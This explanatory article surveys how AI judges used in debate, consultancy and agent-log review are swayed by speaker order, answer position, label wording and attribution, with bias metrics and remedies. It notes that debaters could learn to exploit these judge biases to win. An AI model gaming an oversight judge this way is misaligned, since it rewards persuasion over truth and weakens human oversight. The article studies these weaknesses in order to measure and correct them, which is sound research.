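# How speaker order, names and roles in a transcript affect AI judges

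## AI judges and the transcripts they read

An AI judge is a language model that gives a verdict or a score on text that others wrote. Developers use AI judges to compare chatbots, to supply the reward signal for training new models, and to check the work of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the practice, represents the judge as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ). The inputs C₁, …, Cₙ are one or more candidate texts, and the result R is a score for each of them, a ranking, or a selection of the best.

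The text an AI judge reads is often a transcript, a written record of an exchange between several parties, with speaker labels such as "Debater A" or "User" to mark whose turn it is. Besides the arguments, the judge can see who spoke first, what the speakers are called and what role each of them had, any of which could affect the verdict.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for a person to check alone. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Each agent is trained to win this zero-sum game.

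"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge reads this single line of argument in place of everything that could be said about the two places, including their beaches and weather. The debaters choose that line by each looking for the weakest point in the other's case.

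This hope has a mathematical version, in which the human judge is replaced by an algorithm that runs in polynomial time (roughly, one whose running time stays manageable as problems grow) and the agents play perfectly. If the judge only checks a single agent's answer, the method can solve problems in the class NP. With a debate of polynomial length, it can solve all problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, which most researchers believe is far larger than NP. Irving and his co-authors call this an analogy. Whether it carries over to real judges depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

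The debate proposal needs verdicts that follow the arguments, because a refutation is worth making only if it changes the verdict. Training reinforces whatever wins, so if the judge favors the last speaker, that speaker's lies earn reward along with its true statements, and the first speaker earns less for an honest objection. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write that winning strategies must lead judges to informed decisions rather than trick or confuse them.

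In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues warned that going first in a debate could be a significant advantage or disadvantage. They proposed letting both agents speak at the same time, holding each debate twice with the order reversed, or giving one side extra points, as Go does for the second player. Their plan already included AI judges. Because they expected human time to run short, they suggested training models to predict human verdicts and letting those models judge most debates.

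Later experiments use two basic formats. In a simultaneous debate, both sides write each round without seeing the other's turn in that round. In a sequential debate, the second speaker sees the first speaker's turn before writing. Some studies also give the two sides different jobs. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer gives an answer and defends it, and a critic decides whether to agree or disagree. In stricter versions, the critic must always argue against the answer.

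### Consultancy

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison for testing whether debate helps. A human judge chooses between two answers to a question about a story the judge hasn't read. A single consultant who has read the story argues for one of the answers, and the judge may question the consultant before deciding. Whether the consultant has to defend the right answer or the wrong one is random. The consultant gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the judge reads the same amount of argument per round in both formats.

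The set-up is deliberately harsh. It imitates a bad case of training on human feedback, where raters can't tell true answers from false ones and reward whatever sounds true. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran the same comparison with AI judges and had the consultant argue each question twice, once for each answer. This may make consultancy too easy to beat, because half the time the consultant is defending an answer it would not have given. In open consultancy, the consultant instead chooses which answer to argue for.

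*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that consultancy has the same structure as ordinary chatbot use, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Consultancy has no rival speaker, so no one competes for the last word. But the judge still knows the speaker is an advocate, and still reads two answers in some order.

### Logs of what an agent did

*Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges of agent runs, defines the record of a run as a combined list of the user's messages, the assistant's messages, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. The judge usually doesn't choose between rival answers. The prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), for instance, tells the model to act as a neutral and impartial judge, look for errors in the log, and output TRUE if the agent completed its instruction and FALSE if it failed. Companies also use such judges for safety. OpenAI's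 *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a model-based reviewer among the layers that monitor its internal agents.

In a log, the speaker label is often a chat role, the system, user or assistant tag that a chat model's input format attaches to each message. This adds a complication that debates mostly lack, because the judge is also a chat model and its own replies carry the assistant tag. An action in an earlier assistant message can therefore look like the judge's own, while the same action pasted into a user message looks like someone else's. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) bases its experiments on this difference and distinguishes between the author named in the prompt, the author implied by the conversation's layout, and the true author.

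### Five cues in one transcript

Here, a cue is any feature of the prompt or transcript, apart from the evidence and reasoning, that a judge could react to. The fictional debate below contains five cues. Its six turns follow the format used in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), in which models debated detective stories before human judges. There are two openings that lay out facts, two arguments, and two rebuttals that may reinterpret the evidence but not add to it. The judge's prompt is:

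> Debater A has answered the question below. Debater B must show that the answer is wrong. Read their debate and decide which answer is right.
>
> Question: Why did the bakery's freezer warm up overnight?
>
> Answer 1 (Debater B): Somebody left the door open.
>
> Answer 2 (Debater A): The power failed.
>
> Reply with 1 or 2.

| Turn | Speaker label | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debater A | The bakery closed at 21:00. At six the next morning the freezer stood at 4 °C and the oven clock was flashing 0:00. |
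| 2 | Debater B | The freezer's thermometer runs on mains power and takes a reading every ten minutes. The readings climb from 21:10 onward. One is missing, at 03:00. In the morning a box of butter lay in the freezer's doorway. |
| 3 | Debater A | An oven clock flashes after it loses power, and a freezer without power warms up. One cause explains both. |
| 4 | Debater B | I serviced commercial freezers for twenty years. When one starts warming ten minutes after closing time, look at the door. The box held it open. |
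| 5 | Debater A | The box could have fallen when the baker opened the door at six. And an open door doesn't make a clock flash. |
| 6 | Debater B | The clock proves a power cut, but not a long one. With a single reading missing, the power was off for less than twenty minutes, and by then the freezer had been warming for almost six hours. |

Turn order is who speaks first and last in the exchange. In this example, Debater A opens and Debater B closes. Answer position is where a side or answer appears in the judge's prompt, and here Debater B's answer is listed first. A judge who replies "1" might be favoring the last speaker or the first answer listed, and we can't tell which from this one verdict. The two cues are easiest to confuse in simultaneous debates, where neither side speaks first but one must still appear first on the page. In the transcripts of Kenton and colleagues, the debater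 Alice always appears above the debater Bob, which is a matter of answer position even though it can look like turn order.

Label wording is the choice of speaker labels, such as "Debater A" and "Debater B", "Alice" and "Bob", or "Me" and a username. Identity or expertise that a speaker claims, such as the twenty years of servicing freezers in turn 4, is a separate cue. An experimenter who relabels Debater B as "Freezer engineer" changes both the label wording and the claimed expertise.

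The first two sentences of the prompt state each side's role. One side proposed an answer and the other has to attack it. Swapping the names "Debater A" and "Debater B" throughout doesn't change which side is the attacker. Role is harder to separate from turn order than from names, because a critic needs an answer to criticise and so nearly always speaks second.

### What counts as bias

Bias here means a change in verdict when nothing changes except a cue that carries no information about the right answer. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this in CALM, a benchmark for biases of AI judges. The judge receives a prompt P, which contains an instruction, a question and two responses, and returns a verdict y. The experimenter then alters the instruction or a response without affecting the correctness of the responses, and the judge returns a second verdict ŷ.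 If y and ŷ differ, the judge is biased.

These tests are valid only if the alteration doesn't change the quality of the answer. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defends this assumption for its own tests in two ways. Some of its cues are stock phrases that leave the text of the answer unchanged. Others require rewriting the answer, and for those, human raters checked that its apparent quality had not measurably changed.

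Many cues are informative, however. In turn 6, Debater B uses a fact from turn 2 to show that the power cut was too short and came too late, and a judge who sides with Debater B after reading this rebuttal may be judging well. Debater A may have had a reply (the thermometer might have a backup battery), but the format left no turn for it. The format can therefore create a last-word advantage, the gain to the side whose final turn the other side cannot answer, even when the judge weighs every sentence fairly.

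Expertise works in a similar way. People who have serviced freezers for twenty years are right about freezers more often than the rest of us, so a judge should give that credential some weight if someone has checked it. Nobody checked it in turn 4, and any debater could have typed that sentence, including one assigned a false answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a cue that does deserve trust. Its debaters quote from a story that the judge can't see, a program checks each quotation against the source and tags it as verified or unverified, and the judge is told to believe only the verified ones.

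A critic's role can also be informative if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Delays can be informative too. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches, so the researchers released each round's speeches only after both were in.

Experimenters usually get around the problem by assigning the cue at random. If a coin toss decides which debater claims to be an engineer, the claim is no evidence of who is right in that experiment. The judge isn't told about the coin toss and may be applying a rule that works well enough elsewhere, so some measured bias is more reasonable than it looks. The same rule can still mislead the judge in a debate where the speakers choose their own credentials.

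### Changing one cue at a time

The basic test follows from the definition: keep the words of the arguments, change one cue, and compare the two verdicts. It needs one more ingredient, because AI judges sometimes change their verdict when they read the very same prompt again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore send each original prompt twice. Let RR be the share of verdicts that survive the change of cue and CR the share that survive plain repetition. Their measure of bias is the excess,

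E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR.

If a new label reverses 18 verdicts in 100 and repetition alone reverses 7, the excess, E, is 11 in 100, or 0.11. The experimenters call this a bias only if the lower end of the 95% interval for E is above 0.05, which excludes tiny but statistically detectable effects. The sign is reversed for tests in which the verdict should change. In one such test, the experimenters break the reasoning in the better answer, and the judge's error is to keep its old verdict.

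A cue's effect on accuracy depends on which side gets it. A fake citation causes extra errors in a judge that favors citations only when it is attached to the worse answer, and in a judge that distrusts them only when it is attached to the better one. Lukassen and colleagues therefore test several cues on the better answer and on the worse one. When they test notes about a speaker's identity, they also include a bland one, "software engineer", to measure the effect of adding any note at all. Liu and colleagues, who test how styles of argument affect human judges, likewise apply each manipulation sometimes to the side that accuses the true culprit and sometimes to the side that accuses an innocent suspect. This lets them distinguish a pull toward the manipulated side from a pull toward the truth.

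Turn order is hard to test this way. If turn 6 of the bakery debate moved to the top, it would answer an objection that nobody had made yet. Khan and colleagues could show the judge each finished debate a second time with the debaters in the opposite order, because their debaters write simultaneously. Kenton and colleagues generated new debates for the reverse order. These contain different words, so a changed verdict might reflect a better argument rather than the change in order.

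These tests are necessary because a judge's accuracy often doesn't reveal its biases. A judge that is certain, and right, about 60 debates in 100, and picks Answer 1 whenever it is unsure, would score 100% if the right answer always came first. Lukassen and colleagues found that the better response always comes first in CALM's data, and shuffled the order. With the right answer first in half of the debates, this judge would score 80%, the same as the average for a judge that tossed a coin in the 40 doubtful cases. The one-cue test distinguishes these two judges. Swapping the answers reverses all 40 of the biased judge's doubtful verdicts, while repetition reverses none. For the coin-tosser, swapping and repetition each reverse about 20, so the excess is zero.

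Biases in opposite directions can also cancel out in a total, which is a reason to test individual questions as well, as *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) does for answer position. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which studies AI models as courtroom judges, points out that a judge can be equally inaccurate for men and women and still be biased by gender. For example, it might give one group sentences that are six months too long and the other group sentences that are six months too short.

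A judge's habit of always giving the same verdict can go unnoticed in the same way. If 80% of a proposer's answers are right, a judge that approves everything is 80% accurate. Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 for this reason. The F1 score for a verdict combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of cases deserving that verdict that the judge catches. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". The judge that approves everything gets 0.89 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.44.

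How much an experiment can isolate depends on which cue it changes. Experiments that swap the answers or rename the speakers give the cleanest evidence because they leave every argument unchanged. Measuring deference, the tendency to agree more readily with a claim because a speaker made it, requires comparing judgments of the same claim with and without a speaker attached. Other studies keep the speaker and change the stated source. Some name an expert, while others, such as *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), name either the judge itself or another model. Studies of agent logs can move an action from one chat role to another without changing its content.

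Experiments on who speaks last usually have to let the debaters write new turns, so they measure the effect of the whole format. They can't fully separate a judge's bias toward the final speaker from the advantage of an unanswered rebuttal. Training runs with a fixed proposer and critic combine even more factors, since the two sides differ in role, turn order and skill. But only training can show whether debaters learn to exploit a judge's biases when doing so helps them win.

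## Experiments that swap the order of answers or their labels

### The swap test

The swap test is the one-cue test applied to answer position. An experimenter shows the judge a question and two answers, without naming their authors, and then repeats the prompt with the answers exchanged. The experimenter must work out which answer each verdict refers to, because in the bakery debate, for example, "1" means the open door in the original prompt and the power cut in the swapped one. A judge that consistently picks the open door therefore replies "1" and then "2", while replying "1" both times means it has picked a position.

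When experimenters swap the order of two answers, they usually leave labels such as "1" and "A" in place. A judge that picks "2" both before and after the swap may therefore favor either the second position or the label "2". Distinguishing these preferences requires further prompts that vary position and label separately.

### Three measures

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, ran the test on 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. The answers came from about 40 models and covered 22 tasks in two benchmarks, MTBench (chat questions) and DevBench (software development). The judges gave over 150,000 verdicts, which the researchers summarized with three measures.

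Repetition stability (RS) is the share of verdicts that agree with the judge's most frequent verdict when it reads an identical prompt several times:

RS = (1/N) Σⱼ (mⱼ / nⱼ)

N is the number of prompts, nⱼ is how many times the judge read prompt j, and mⱼ is how many times it gave its most common verdict on that prompt. A judge that answers A, A, A to one prompt and A, A, B to another scores (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.

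Position consistency (PC) is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders:

PC = (pairs with the same winner in both orders) / (all pairs judged)

Preference fairness (PF) gives the direction of the inconsistent verdicts. Let r be the number of pairs in which the judge chose the second place both times, and p the number in which it chose the first place both times. The raw score weights each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs:

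PF_raw = r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p)

Shi and colleagues then rescale this so that −1 means the judge always picks the first answer, +1 means it always picks the second, and 0 means it has no preference for either position. The raw formula equals (r² − p²)/(r + p), which simplifies to r − p.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders. It picks the same answer both times in 80 pairs, whichever answer came second in 15, and whichever came first in 5. Its position consistency (PC) is 0.80. Its raw fairness score is 15 × 0.75 − 5 × 0.25 = 10 on a scale from −100 to 100. This gives a PF of 0.10, a slight lean toward the second answer. If the 20 inconsistent pairs had split evenly, PC would still be 0.80 but PF would be zero.

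Most of the capable judges had a repetition stability above 0.85, and Shi and colleagues conclude that random variation doesn't explain the judges' position bias. But with three repetitions of each prompt, a judge choosing at random between two options would score 0.75 on average. GPT-4's score of 0.97 on both benchmarks is therefore consistent with little random variation, while 0.85 is consistent with a fair amount. Lukassen and colleagues' excess measure is stricter because it subtracts the reversals that repetition alone produces.

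On MTBench, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each picked the same answer in both orders 82% of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro each did so 57% of the time. On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku fell to 23%, with a preference fairness of 0.75, meaning that nearly all its inconsistent verdicts favored the second answer. The direction and size of the bias also changed with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost neutral on MTBench (0.01) but favored the second answer on DevBench (0.22), while GPT-4 went from almost neutral (0.02) to favoring the first (−0.13). Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the results suggest that a correction based on a judge's bias on one kind of question may not work on another.

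Judges were least consistent when the two answers were of similar quality. Shi and colleagues measured quality by win rate, counting a consistent win as 1 and a tie or an inconsistent pair of verdicts as one half. Verdicts on a model's answers were more consistent the further its win rate was from 50%. The length of the questions and answers hardly affected consistency.

Part of this pattern follows from how win rates are calculated. A judge that is inconsistent on 40 pairs in 100 can't give any model a win rate above 80%, so inconsistency itself makes the quality gap look smaller. A measure of quality that didn't depend on the same verdicts would be better evidence. Still, Shi and colleagues also found strong position bias on the questions where the 15 judges disagreed most, as one would expect if close calls are more vulnerable to it.

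### Place, label and last word in human debates

Unlike a pair of separate answers, a debate has a last speaker. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) separately examined the effects of position, label and speaking last, using debates between people on the website debate.org. In each debate, Pro supports a motion and Con opposes it. They alternate for three to five rounds, and the site's users vote on who argued more convincingly. The researchers kept only debates decided by more than two votes.

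Measured only by accuracy, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 looked like good judges. On 1,500 debates, they agreed with the voters up to 82% and 86% of the time, respectively. Two of the researchers judged 75 debates themselves and agreed with the voters 77% and 79% of the time.

On the site, Con spoke last in about 78% of debates and also won more often than Pro. Always picking the last speaker as the winner is right 67.5% of the time, so a judge could gain accuracy by doing so. To remove this advantage, Liu and colleagues built a balanced set of 1,300 debates. Pro opened half of them and Con the other half, and each side won half of the debates it opened.

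Their prompt gives the whole debate, with a label on every turn, and ends with an instruction that names the two labels the judge may reply with. "Place" in this study means the order in which that instruction names the two sides, which the researchers could change without touching the debate. They could also swap the labels, so that Pro was "B" instead of "A". They couldn't change who spoke last, so they compared debates that Pro closed with debates that Con closed.

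| Cue, with the labels A and B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Place: verdicts that changed in favor of the side named second, and against it | 86 and 25 | 54 and 6 |
| Label: debates in which the judge chose "B" under both labelings, and "A" under both | 178 and 59 | 36 and 4 |
| Last word: share of debates given to Pro when Pro closed, and when Con closed | 61% and 33% | 55% and 45% |

Each cell is based on about 1,300 debates. The place test compares a fixed order with a random one, so the order changed in only about half of the debates. Swapping the order in all of them would probably have reversed more verdicts.

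Other labels sometimes had a far larger effect. When the sides were labeled "1" and "−1", GPT-3.5 chose "−1" under both labelings in 556 debates and "1" in only 33. For GPT-4, the counts were 166 and 11. Swapping the names "Pro" and "Con" produced even more reversals in GPT-4 (587), but those are hard to interpret because the debate text usually reveals which side is which. A reply of "Con" may therefore have referred to the side that opposed the motion.

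The last-word result was statistically significant for both models under every set of labels. When Pro closed the debate, its share of verdicts was 26 to 34 percentage points higher with GPT-3.5 and 6 to 10 points higher with GPT-4, depending on the labels. Unlike the place and label results, these figures come from comparing different debates. The debates were balanced so that the closing side hadn't won the vote more often, but the comparison still can't separate the models' preference for the final text from the advantage of a rebuttal that the other side had no chance to answer.

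Liu and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 favored Pro and GPT-4 favored Con even when both positions and labels were shuffled. This bias complicated a pilot in which they asked GPT-3.5 to explain its evaluation before giving a verdict, a method that earlier work had recommended against position bias. The model then gave more debates to Pro than it did when the researchers only shuffled the positions. Con was always named second in that prompt, so the explanation may have added a bias toward Pro that offset the bias toward the second position without removing it. The main results on position, labels and who spoke last also held for GPT-4 on a second, much smaller set of 52 debates.

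### Newer judges still differ widely

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, October 2026) reports swap tests on three judges, two of them much newer than those above. Each judge compared 1,000 pairs of news summaries in both orders. It could declare a tie and had to reply with a single letter. The researchers turned off random sampling to reduce the role of chance.

| Judge | Pairs whose verdict changed with the order | Second summary chosen both times | First summary chosen both times | Other changes |
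|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 27 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 | 36 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second for 79% of the 1,000 pairs, compared with 27% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 was far more sensitive to order than GPT-4o-mini despite being newer, so the choice of judge mattered more here than its release date.

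The prompt didn't let the judge reason before giving its letter, so these results may not hold for a judge that reasons first. It also labeled the first summary "Assistant A" and the second "Assistant B", so the apparent preference for the second position could partly be a preference for the letter B.

### Letters and instructions

A test on an older model shows that this worry is realistic. *Your LLM Judge may be biased* reports how the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 classified 10,000 snippets of movie reviews as positive or negative. With the choices "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive", it was right about every positive review but only 15% of the negative ones. When the experimenters swapped the meanings, so that "(B)" stood for negative, the model favored "negative" instead.

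The model still favored "(B)" when the experimenters listed it above "(A)", so a preference for the last choice could not fully explain the earlier results. When they labeled the choices "(P)" for positive and "(N)" for negative instead, the model got 75% of the positive and 96% of the negative reviews right, which showed that the letter had caused most of the errors.

Neutral labels helped less in tests on later models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports results from the Collective Intelligence Project. Overall, eight models chose "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time. Labels with no natural order, such as "ID_123", reduced this preference by 4 to 7 percentage points, but it often remained noticeable.

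Padolsey also told the judges to avoid position biases. With the labels "(A)" and "(B)", this instruction raised the second option's share of choices by more than 5 percentage points. With other labels it had different effects. He gives no trial counts, so some of these differences may be noise, but the result is still a reason to test such an instruction before relying on it.

### Why a model might favor a place or a letter

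The way these models process text may partly explain position bias. They use causal attention, which lets each word draw on the words before it but not on those after it, so the first answer can affect how the model processes the second, but not the reverse. The two answers also differ in their positional embeddings, the numbers that encode where each word stands. Shi and colleagues cite methods that remove position bias by modifying these two components, which suggests that the components contribute to it. These components don't explain which position a judge favors, since judges with the same general design favor different positions, and one judge can favor different positions on different tasks.

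Training data more plausibly explains the preference between letters. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the labels M and N, which are adjacent in the alphabet but rarely used to label lists, and found almost no preference. They attribute the preference for B over A to how people conventionally use those letters. One reader of the Llama 2 post suggested that B is the correct answer in multiple-choice tests more often than chance, and that the model had learned this. The experimenters didn't know the cause. Neither idea obviously explains why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred "−1" to "1".

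### A simple model of order effects

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Its form is the one that Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, fit to the verdicts of real judges. Let q be how much better one answer is than the other, and b the strength of the judge's order effect. The chance that the judge picks the better answer is

σ(q + b) if the better answer is in the favored place, and

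σ(q − b) if it is in the other place,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

If the better answer has a quality advantage of q = 0.8 and the order effect is b = 0.6, the judge picks that answer 80% of the time in the favored place (σ(1.4) = 0.80) and 55% of the time in the other (σ(0.2) = 0.55). The average is 68%, close to the 69% (σ(0.8)) that a judge with no order effect would score. An accuracy test with shuffled answers would therefore barely reveal the bias, even though moving an answer from one place to the other changes its chance of being picked by 25 percentage points.

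If the answers are closer in quality, say q = 0.2, the better one wins 69% of the time in the favored place and only 40% in the other. With q = 3, it wins 97% and 92% of the time. The same order effect matters most when the answers are close in quality, which is consistent with what Shi and colleagues observed. A judge without random sampling always returns its likelier verdict, so its verdict changes with the order whenever q is smaller than b.

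Zhang and colleagues estimated order effects for their three judges with a similar model. Converted to the scale used here, b is about 0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, all toward the second answer. At 4.7, a judge would choose the second of two equally good summaries roughly 99 times out of 100. Their method may understate strong order effects. In a simulation where they set a judge's bias parameter to 2.0, the estimate settled at 1.40.

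### Remedies

**Judging both orders and averaging.** Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, prompt the judge once in each order and average the outputs. Under the logistic model, Cai and colleagues prove that the average always favors the same answer as an unbiased judge would, but is closer to 50%. In the illustration, it is closer by one percentage point. A judge with b = 4.7 gives the right answer a probability of 99.6% in one order and 2% in the other, which average to 51%, while an unbiased judge would give 69%. The average still favors the right answer, but by too little to show up in a modest number of sampled verdicts.

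Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities removes the order effect. The log-odds in the two orders are q + b and q − b, so their mean is exactly q. This requires the judge's probabilities, because log-odds can't be computed from a verdict of "A" or "B" alone.

Access to probabilities also helps with ordinary averaging. Suppose a judge gives the open door a 90% chance in one order and 40% in the other. Its two written verdicts contradict each other, but the average probability for the open door is 65%. Wang and colleagues found that letting a judge reason before its verdict makes the probabilities more extreme, which leaves less information to average. When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers on the RewardBench benchmark, the typical spread of its judgments, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it.

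**Calling disagreements ties.** When only the written verdicts are available, some benchmarks declare a tie whenever the two orders disagree. In the illustration, if the two verdicts are independent, the better answer wins 44% of pairs and the worse one wins 9%. When there is a winner, it is the better answer 83% of the time, compared with 69% for an unbiased judge. But the other 47% of pairs are ties, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the news summaries, over 90% would be ties.

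Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, object that this method doubles the cost and leaves the judge as unreliable as before. The method also records a tie both when the answers are equally good and when the judge followed the order. That is tolerable in a leaderboard built from thousands of comparisons, but if the verdict is supposed to reward the winner of one debate, a tie gives the debaters nothing to learn from.

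**Training on swapped pairs.** Zhu and colleagues trained open models as judges on comparisons that GPT-4 had scored, and added a copy of each comparison with the answers and their scores swapped. In a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 3,500 comparisons, adding the copies raised consistency between the two orders from 73.5% to 78.9%. The share of pairs in which the model favored the first answer fell from 19.8% to 15.3%, so most of the bias remained. A model with 33 billion parameters, trained on 100,000 comparisons without swapped copies, reached a higher consistency of 87.9%.

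The same experiments show why a judge's consistency and the direction of its bias need separate measures. When the small model explained itself before scoring, the gap between how often it favored the first answer and how often it favored the second fell from 13.1 to 4.5 points. Its consistency barely rose, from 73.5% to 74.4%. The model still reversed about a quarter of its verdicts, but those reversals were split more evenly between favoring the first answer and favoring the second.

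Cai and colleagues use a statistical method, DIAL, to correct the judges' verdicts afterward without changing the judges themselves. DIAL estimates a quality score for each chatbot from each judge, and one order effect for each judge, by finding the values that best fit all the verdicts together. It then ranks the chatbots by quality score with the order effect removed, and uses a limited number of human verdicts to bring the ranking closer to human preferences. The data consisted of more than 410,000 judgments by 21 AI judges, whose order effects differed in both size and direction.

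In one test, the researchers kept all the verdicts given with the answers in one order and only 5% of those given with the order reversed. Rankings that didn't account for order got much worse, while DIAL's remained stable, even after the researchers added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time regardless of its content.

DIAL assumes, however, that a judge has the same order effect on every pair. In simulations that broke this assumption, the error in the estimated order effects roughly tripled, from 0.039 to 0.114, though DIAL still produced better rankings than a version that ignored order. DIAL also needs the same contestants to meet many times, which is a larger limitation for debates. It can rank 20 chatbots overall, but a single debate about a freezer doesn't provide those repeated meetings. An experimenter could estimate a judge's order effect on other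 debates and subtract it, but the order effects that Shi and colleagues measured changed from task to task, so the estimate may not apply.

**Using several judges.** Zhang and colleagues suggest that combining judges lets their order effects cancel out. That works only if the judges favor different positions, but all three of theirs favored the second answer, one of them only slightly. Padolsey also warns that a group of models can share a bias and even reinforce it.

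### Why turns are harder to swap than answers

Each answer in a list means the same thing in any position, so an experimenter can easily swap thousands of pairs. The turns of a debate reply to one another, as in the bakery example, so they no longer make sense when swapped.

Swapping the two listed answers in the bakery prompt and averaging the verdicts cancels out any bias toward the first-listed answer. But Debater B speaks last in both versions, so averaging doesn't remove any advantage the judge gives the final speaker. Training on swapped answers has the same limitation.

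A tournament might partly avoid the problem. Cai and colleagues prove that one can estimate an order effect even if no pair appears in both orders, provided that the comparisons form a loop in which the orders don't cancel out. Three debaters who all meet one another, with a fixed closing speaker in each pairing, always form such a loop. Given enough debates, the same method could estimate the effect of speaking last without rewriting any turns. This would require assuming that each debater argues equally well in either position, and the estimate would still combine the judge's order bias with the real advantage of a rebuttal that the opponent can't answer.

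Changing the turn order usually means writing new turns, so the way each debate was produced needs a closer look, both in the experiments that found an advantage for the second speaker and in those where randomizing the order was enough.

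## Experiments that attribute the same claim to a speaker

A swap test changes a claim's position in the transcript, but each claim also has a speaker. To measure how much an AI judge defers to speakers, experimenters show it the same claim once as a bare statement and once attributed to a speaker.

### A statement or a speaker

In *From Fact to Judgment*, Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) compare how AI judges assess the same answer as a statement and as a speaker's reply. They use TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions that invite popular misconceptions, and give each question a right and a wrong answer. For example, the wrong answer to what happens if you eat watermelon seeds is that you grow watermelons in your stomach. In the statement version, the prompt presents this as "the correct answer" and includes the question "Is this statement correct?" In the speaker version, Speaker 1 asks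 the question, Speaker 2 gives the answer, and the judge must decide whether Speaker 2 is correct. The judge chooses "1" for yes or "2" for no and adds a short explanation.

Three of the five judges agreed with claims more often when a speaker made them than when they appeared as statements. GPT-4o-mini endorsed 60% of the right answers when they came as statements and 75% when a speaker gave them, but its endorsement of wrong answers also rose, from 20% to 33%. Mistral Small 3 and Gemma 3 12B shifted in the same way. Llama 3.2 3B barely changed, and Llama 3.1 8B agreed slightly less with speakers.

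*DialDefer* (Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a measure of the shift and extended the test to nine question sets, including TruthfulQA, and to 280 real conflicts from Reddit.

### The Dialogic Deference Score

Average accuracy can miss deference completely, because a judge that agrees more with everyone gains on the right answers and loses on the wrong ones. The Dialogic Deference Score (DDS) therefore combines four accuracies:

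DDS = (accuracy on correct speakers − accuracy on true statements) − (accuracy on incorrect speakers − accuracy on false statements)

In an example from Rabbani and colleagues, a judge correctly judges 60% of true statements and 80% of false ones. When speakers make the same claims, it correctly judges 75% of the correct speakers and 65% of the incorrect ones. Its average accuracy is 70% in both cases, but its DDS is (75 − 60) − (65 − 80) = +30. A negative score would mean the judge agrees less with speakers than with statements, which the researchers call skepticism.

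The formula becomes simpler in terms of agreement. Let T and F be the percentages of true and false statements that the judge endorses, and T′ and F′ the percentages it endorses when a speaker makes the same claims. The judge is right about a false claim when it doesn't endorse it, so its accuracy on false claims is 100 − F or 100 − F′. Then

DDS = (T′ − T) − [(100 − F′) − (100 − F)] = (T′ − T) + (F′ − F).

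The score is the rise in agreement with true claims plus the rise in agreement with false ones. In the example, the judge's agreement rises from 60% to 75% on true claims and from 20% to 35% on false ones, so the score is 30 points. Its overall rate of agreement rises by half the score, or 15 points. Average accuracy changes by half the difference between the two rises, which is zero here because the rises are equal.

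A judge can therefore have a positive score even when its accuracy improves. On SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, GPT-4o-mini rejected almost half of the true claims in the statement version. When the claims were attributed to a speaker, it endorsed 18 percentage points more of the true ones and 8 points more of the false ones. This gave it a score of +26, but its accuracy rose from 70% to 75%.

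### Differences between judges and subjects

The published version of *DialDefer* covers five judges. Rabbani and colleagues report that, on average, the judges' scores were 15.9 points from zero, while accuracy changed by less than 2 points. A score of that size means that the judge's rate of agreement changed by about 8 points.

The January 2026 preprint gives separate results for four of the judges. Half of the claims were true, so a judge with no bias toward agreeing or disagreeing would endorse 50% of them.

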